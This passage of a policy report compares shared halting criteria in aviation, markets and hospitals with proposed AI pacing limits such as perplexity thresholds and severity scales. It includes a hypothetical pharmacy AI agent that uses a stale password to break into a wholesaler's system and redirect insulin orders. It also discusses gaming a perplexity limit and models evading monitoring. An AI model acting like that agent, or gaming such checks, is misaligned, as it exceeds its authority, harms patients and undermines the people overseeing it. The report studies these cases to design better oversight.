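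The American and European rules on unsafe aircraft were nearly identical. Both call for action when an aircraft has an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in others of the same design. Neither specifies how sure the regulator must be when the cause of a crash is still unknown, so the two agencies applied different standards of evidence, and that alone led them to act a day apart.

International practice also gives a leading role to the regulator that originally approved an aircraft's design. Other countries usually rely on that regulator because it knows the design best, and this can prevent confusion over who should act. For the MAX, it was the FAA. In March 2019 most other regulators decided not to wait for the FAA, and the MAX would have kept flying longer if they had.

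Those few days of delay were probably not very dangerous. The MAX had crashed twice in roughly 500,000 flights, a rate of four crashes per million. Airlines worldwide were making about 8,600 MAX flights a week, so two more days of flying by the entire fleet would have carried about a 1 percent chance of another crash. U.S. airlines had about a fifth of the aircraft, so the chance from the FAA's delay was around 0.2 percent, which is still a high risk by the standards of modern aviation.

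The earlier decision to let the MAX keep flying did far more harm. In December 2018, after the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix its flight-control software. The agency had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the fix. Agreeing on what level of estimated risk required action, and by when, might have done more good than agreeing on what to do after a second crash.

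Regulators didn't end the grounding together either. The United States cleared the MAX to fly in November 2020, and Canada and the European Union followed in January 2021 with some requirements of their own. Some of these differences were useful, because foreign regulators had lost confidence in the FAA's original approval and checked the repairs themselves. If they had all promised to follow a single regulator, the public would have had only that regulator's judgment on whether the aircraft was safe.

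### What the more successful criteria had in common

The criteria that worked best measured something quickly, named who had to act, and led to a response that was automatic or cheap.

| Criterion | What it measures, and how fast | Who acts | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price limits | Price, continuously | Listing exchange | Automatic five-minute pause | Ended the mismatch between venues, with many poorly judged halts in 2015 |
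| MERIT's calling criteria | Vital signs, at each check | Any member of the ward staff | Call to a specialist team | Many more calls, no clear benefit |
| NEWS | Vital signs, at each check | Ward nurse, then a doctor | Urgent review | Probably fewer cardiac arrests, uncertain effect on deaths |
| Bank capital triggers | Capital, from quarterly accounts | Bank's supervisor | Compulsory limits, then closure | Failures still caused losses |
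| US volcano alert scale | Many signs, weighed by scientists | Local observatory | Public warning | Common vocabulary, unknown effect on safety |
| Rules on unsafe aircraft | Evidence of a shared fault, over days or months | Each national regulator | Grounding a fleet | Different decisions on the same facts |

Only the price limits clearly have all three features. The bank triggers show that a named actor with a legal duty can still act late if the number it depends on arrives late. With the MAX, each regulator knew it had the power to act, but grounding the plane was very expensive and the evidence took days to arrive, which made waiting attractive.

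The hospital studies give some idea of how much the last feature matters. MERIT and NEWS both relied on readings that staff could take in minutes, but somebody then had to decide to call. Hogan and colleagues found 9.8 percent fewer cardiac arrests in hospitals that recorded scores electronically instead of on paper, about the same reduction as for NEWS itself. Electronic systems add up the points correctly, and some alert a doctor without waiting for a nurse. However, the result was weaker in an analysis of only the hospitals that changed systems during the study. Scott and colleagues found larger falls in mortality in hospitals that introduced NEWS as part of a package, which often included a set procedure for calling an emergency team.

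In some hospitals, a patient's early warning score can trigger a call to the medical emergency team automatically. *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning score* describes one such hospital. This avoids relying on a nurse who may be reluctant to call, but a hospital that did it for every NEWS2 score of 5 would need far more doctors. In the Nottingham data, it would have meant about 9,000 calls in six months instead of 586, from the out-of-hours readings of a single specialty.

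An automatic response is therefore easiest to justify when a false alarm does little harm. The stock exchanges could tolerate more than a thousand halts in a morning because each one lasted minutes, and they corrected the reference price the following year. A regulator that grounded an aircraft fleet after every unexplained crash would soon face pressure to raise its threshold or abandon the rule.

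## Proposals for shared AI halting criteria and the objections

AI developers have no agreed measure of danger, unlike stock exchanges, which could share a halting criterion because they all see the same price. Most proposals so far would standardise what AI companies measure but let each company decide when to halt.

### Common categories with separate thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of the industry body's six members at the time: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The frameworks generally set capability thresholds, such as Meta's "PhD level proficiency in biology", to identify models that could enable extreme harm without more safeguards. Once a model reaches a threshold, the developer judges whether the risk that remains after adding safeguards is low enough to continue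 training or release the model.

A halt depends mostly on that later judgment, because a model that reaches a capability threshold can still be sold if its filters are good. The members all cover at least two of the same three dangers (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour), but they share no figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic. The Frontier Model Forum gives "tens of billions of dollars" as an example of large-scale economic damage, which is more than ten times California's threshold.

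The members also measure risk from different baselines, and the Forum thinks the industry would benefit from a common approach. In one option it describes, each developer would keep its safeguards at least as strict as the "current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make that possible. If the baseline means the weakest safeguards on the market, this option would have the same flaw as OpenAI's competitor clause.

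The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what a model can do, with at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also leave a safety margin and explain which risks they would accept. They may continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined its risks are acceptable.

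The code's halting criterion covers training as well as release, but each signatory sets its own tiers. Under the code, one company could set its limit for hacking at a model that breaks into half of the well-defended systems it attacks, and another could set it at one in ten. Signatories must still give the AI Office their reasoning, and the office could ask the laxer company to justify the difference.

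### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and the count later reached 1,171. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

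The statement doesn't include a threshold, a measure or a party to make the decision. This probably made it easier to sign, since people who want a pause tomorrow and people who want one only in an emergency can both support having the option. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

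In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

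### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal for a common threshold on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity is

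*L* = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models score between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to the current software that monitors models' written reasoning.

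This would give developers a condition for restarting as well as one for stopping. Anthropic has argued that a credible pause must also specify who adjudicates. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that Pachocki doesn't name anyone. The outside evaluators Anthropic plans to embed in the company could do part of this job. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would still rely on Anthropic for that access, which could make it awkward for them to rule against the company.

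#### Comparing scores between companies

Perplexity scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, so that the sum in the formula comes to 900 for both. A model that divides the document into 1,000 tokens scores 0.90, while one that divides it into 1,300 scores 0.69 and seems to have reached Pachocki's window.

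Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to use the same test documents, because OpenAI currently tests its models on its own code. Larsen and colleagues think an outside party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

#### Limits that date quickly

A fixed limit can also go out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports METR's analysis of 13 OpenAI models, which found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.05 below the best current score would have lasted more than two years at the old rate. At the new rate, developers would reach it in about four months, perhaps before they had agreed on how to monitor models beyond it.

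The usual remedy is to review the limit regularly, but that gives companies a chance to loosen it whenever it is about to apply. Much of this problem would go away if the rules let companies tighten the limit at any time but loosen it only after reaching the agreed milestone.

#### Gaming and unused progress

A developer subject to a perplexity limit benefits from making its model look worse at prediction. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, which makes its perplexity infinite and lets it pass. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one or be unable to tell whether an unusual training method was an attempt to cheat.

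Another concern about a six-month limit is an overhang, a stock of research progress that developers have made but haven't yet used. If researchers keep finding better training methods during the limit, models could make most of six months' progress soon after it ends. Someone could also steal the methods in the meantime.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They expect people to notice serious cheating and improve the standard, and argue that an overhang is harmful overall only if the later rush outweighs the time gained. They would prefer that developers also limit research on training methods, which would reduce the overhang but be much harder to check.

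### Anthropic's case for several measures

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own scores and called perplexity an excellent research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as a limit. According to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the score through how they train or test a model, and a limit could push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

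The summary includes these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture progress outside pretraining, and the words "and other measurements" would allow adding a measure that does.

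Kaplan would measure a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others, and has separately published figures on the share of its AI research done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing power.

Companies that use several measures must decide how to combine them. Suppose each of three measures catches 80 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Halting a model when any of the measures flags it would catch 99 percent of the dangerous models but also stop 14 percent of the safe ones. Halting only when all three flag it would stop almost no safe models but would catch only 51 percent of the dangerous ones.

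Halting when any one of the three measures raises an alarm makes cheating harder, because the developer has to fool all three. But the measures closest to the danger may be the least reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Four designs applied to one incident

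The parties could share a criterion in at least four ways:

- **A common threshold:** every party must halt a system at the same point.
- **A common severity scale:** the parties rate incidents in the same way, but each chooses its own response.
- **A duty to notify:** a party whose criterion is met must tell the others.
- **A default halt:** the system stops after a set time unless a named person decides otherwise.

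In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain's AI agent runs on a cloud host's servers and uses a developer's model. At 8 p.m. on Saturday, it finds that insulin has sold out. It uses an old password to enter a wholesaler's system and begins redirecting other pharmacies' orders to its chain, one a minute. The wholesaler's drivers load their vans at 6 a.m.

All the parties use this scale:

1. An agent disobeys an instruction, affecting only its own company.
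2. An agent enters someone else's system without permission.
3. An agent changes something there that people's health depends on.
4. Somebody is hurt.

The host's security software flags the logins at 8:30 p.m., so the host knows the incident is at least level 2. The host can't see the changed orders. The developer could see them in the agent's requests to the model, but nobody there is looking. At 5 a.m. a clerk at the wholesaler notices the changes and complains to both companies.

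Under a common threshold of level 3, neither company has to act until the complaint arrives. They then have to halt the agent immediately, and they do so by 5:15. By then the agent has redirected 555 orders, and the wholesaler has 45 minutes to correct them.

With a common scale but separate responses, the host rates the alert as level 2 and emails the customer, as its own policy for that level requires, but the pharmacy's manager is asleep. At 5 a.m. everyone agrees that the incident is level 3, so they don't have to argue about its severity. But the developer's policy at level 3 is to investigate, and the host's is to suspend the agent once a senior manager approves, which takes until 5:45.

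A duty to notify at level 2 works much better here. The host alerts the developer and the regulator at 8:45 p.m. The developer checks the agent's requests, finds the redirected insulin and stops serving the agent at 9:15, after 75 orders. The host had noticed the logins and the developer had a record of the orders, so they needed each other's information. The same duty could fail if the developer's engineer assumed that the host was already dealing with the agent. The regulator couldn't then order a halt, because today's state laws don't give it that power.

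With a default halt at level 2, the host's duty manager has 30 minutes after the alert to decide. The manager can't reach the pharmacy, so the host cuts off the agent's network access at 9 p.m., after 60 orders. But the manager might see a valid password, conclude that the logins were normal and let the agent continue. The agent would then run until the complaint, though the host would have a record of who made that decision.

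| Design | Agent stops | Orders redirected | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold, level 3 | 5:15 a.m. | 555 | Nobody has the evidence in time |
| Common scale, separate responses | 5:45 a.m. | 585 | A party's chosen response may be weak |
| Duty to notify, level 2 | 9:15 p.m. | 75 | Each party may leave the halt to another |
| Default halt, level 2 | 9 p.m. | 60 | The named person may wrongly allow the agent to continue |

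This comparison favours the last two designs because they start at level 2. A common threshold at level 2 would have done better than all the designs compared, requiring the host to halt the agent at 8:30, after 30 orders. But it would also have stopped every agent that logged in to the wrong system by mistake. So the level at which a design applies, and what the parties can see at that level, may matter more than the choice of design.

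The designs can also be combined. At 8:30, the host could both notify the developer and start the 30-minute clock. If the developer found that the logins were harmless, the duty manager could let the agent continue. If the developer found the redirected orders, it could stop the model without waiting for the host.

Tabletop exercises, in which people act out an imagined crisis, would be an inexpensive way to compare these designs. The Frontier Model Forum lists such exercises among the methods researchers use to simulate how AI risks might unfold. Organizers could have different teams work through the same incident under each design. They could give each party only the evidence it would really have, and record who acted, when and why. Including harmless incidents would also help, because otherwise a team could do well by halting everything.

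### Which proposals bind hosts

The proposals for common thresholds are aimed mainly at developers. Pachocki wants "frontier model developers" to adopt the common limits, and Kaplan discusses the same limits for AI labs. The EU code is for providers of general-purpose models. A company that only rents computers to a provider wouldn't have to set risk tiers.

The Frontier Model Forum includes three major hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but its report covers their frameworks for frontier models, not their contracts with cloud customers. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement is a request to the US government, so it doesn't bind any company. A voluntary accord like the White House one depends on the companies continuing to honour it.

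The proposed AI Kill Switch Act comes closest to binding hosts, though it would probably cover only some of those that sell access to models. The jailbreak severity scale that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Google and others wouldn't require a host to halt anything.

Developers could use contracts to hold hosts to shared halting criteria. Anthropic could, for example, require any host that sells Claude to notify it of a level 2 incident within 15 minutes and to cut off the agent unless a named employee objects. This would cover only the hosts that sell its models. In the pharmacy case, the host rents out a server and gets no model from the developer, so the two companies might have no contract. A law or an industry standard for hosts would cover that gap better.

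### Blind spots in a shared criterion

A shared definition can cause everyone who uses it to miss the same incident. The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois all set the same training computation threshold for the models they cover, so none of them would require a report about a dangerous model trained with less.

If one state had used a capability score instead, that state might have covered such a model and passed the report to the others. Companies would have had to follow two definitions, but the extra work would have been fairly small for a company that already tests its models on many benchmarks.

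Parties can reduce the danger by treating the shared criterion as a minimum: everyone must halt at that point, but anyone may halt earlier. This also lets the most cautious party keep its lower threshold. That party might still raise its threshold once it has an official standard to cite, so the agreement should state that complying with the minimum doesn't prove that a system is safe.

### Needless halts and unread reports

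Suppose a host receives 500 level 2 alerts a month, of which 10 are serious. If its duty managers can clear 90 percent of the false alarms within 30 minutes, halting the rest by default would stop 49 harmless agents as well as the 10 dangerous ones. About five needless halts per necessary one might be acceptable if each affects one program for an hour, but not if each shuts down a customer's whole business.

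The problem is worse if one company's alarm also halts work at its competitors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes such a scheme, proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and the other developers pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the danger, reduce it and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

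If five developers each test one safe model, and each test has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance that a false alarm pauses the whole industry is about 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵). Requiring the same model to fail a second, independent test before the other developers pause would reduce this to about 0.2 percent. But if each test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, requiring two failures would catch only 81 percent. A sensible compromise is for the developer to pause and notify the others after the first failure, and for everyone to pause after the second.

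Low notification thresholds cause a different problem, because staff who receive hundreds of minor reports may stop reading them carefully. A severity scale helps if it determines who receives each report. For example, a developer's duty engineer could get every level 2 report about the developer's models, and the regulator could get an immediate message at level 3 and a monthly count of the rest.

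Governments also have reasons to share incident information with each other. Amodei welcomed US steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, which the two countries could use without accepting each other's halting criteria.

### Rules and unfamiliar dangers

Critics can reasonably object that a fixed criterion directs attention to the dangers its writers thought of. A company might continue training a model with a strange new ability because no clause mentions it. Developers accept that new abilities are hard to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observing that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity scores.

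This objection applies more strongly to lists of specific dangers than to a general limit. A company that tests only for hacking and biological weapons can miss a model that is extremely good at manipulating people. A perplexity limit would stop that model too if its general abilities had improved enough, and give people time to find out what it could do. The limit would also stop some models with no new danger, so it is best used to start an investigation.

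Rules can also explicitly leave room for judgment. A halting agreement could let engineers stop a system because they were seriously worried, much as MERIT's criteria let hospital staff call for help on the same grounds. If the agreement makes halting the default, someone can still overrule a false alarm, provided they decide in time and give a reason.

### Antitrust law

American antitrust law may make a shared halting criterion illegal, at least if competing developers agree on it. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but automatically condemn some kinds of agreement. These include agreements between competitors to limit output, and a joint promise to stop developing and releasing models closely resembles one.

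A good safety reason might not make the agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings less safe. The Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. But finding out could take years of litigation, and a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of paying triple damages.

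Felstead sees little risk if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and much more in a formal agreement to pause together. Separate contracts between each developer and the same auditor are easier to defend than a joint agreement, though one company's failed test would still limit another's output. The features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an agreement.

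By the same reasoning, a common severity scale should carry less risk than a common threshold, because each company still chooses its own response. A default halt that one developer adopts for its own systems involves no agreement with a competitor. An agreement between a host and a developer is usually between supplier and customer, although Amazon and Google also compete with the developers whose models they host.

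Pachocki's common limits are harder to classify. Kaplan describes them as something developers could adopt individually, which might make them look less like an agreement, but Pachocki also calls for an "industry standard" that developers are "committed to". If several competitors adopted the same limit after discussing it publicly, a court might still find that they had agreed to it.

The suspicion behind these laws is reasonable. If three developers delayed cheaper models for six months and customers spent $2 billion more on the old ones, the companies would profit even if the delay did nothing for safety. A limit could also protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the AI race when he called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

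Felstead therefore opposes a general exemption for AI companies. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission are reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors, and could explain when they would weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. Felstead would prefer a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Congress would then have to choose the thresholds that the companies haven't agreed on.
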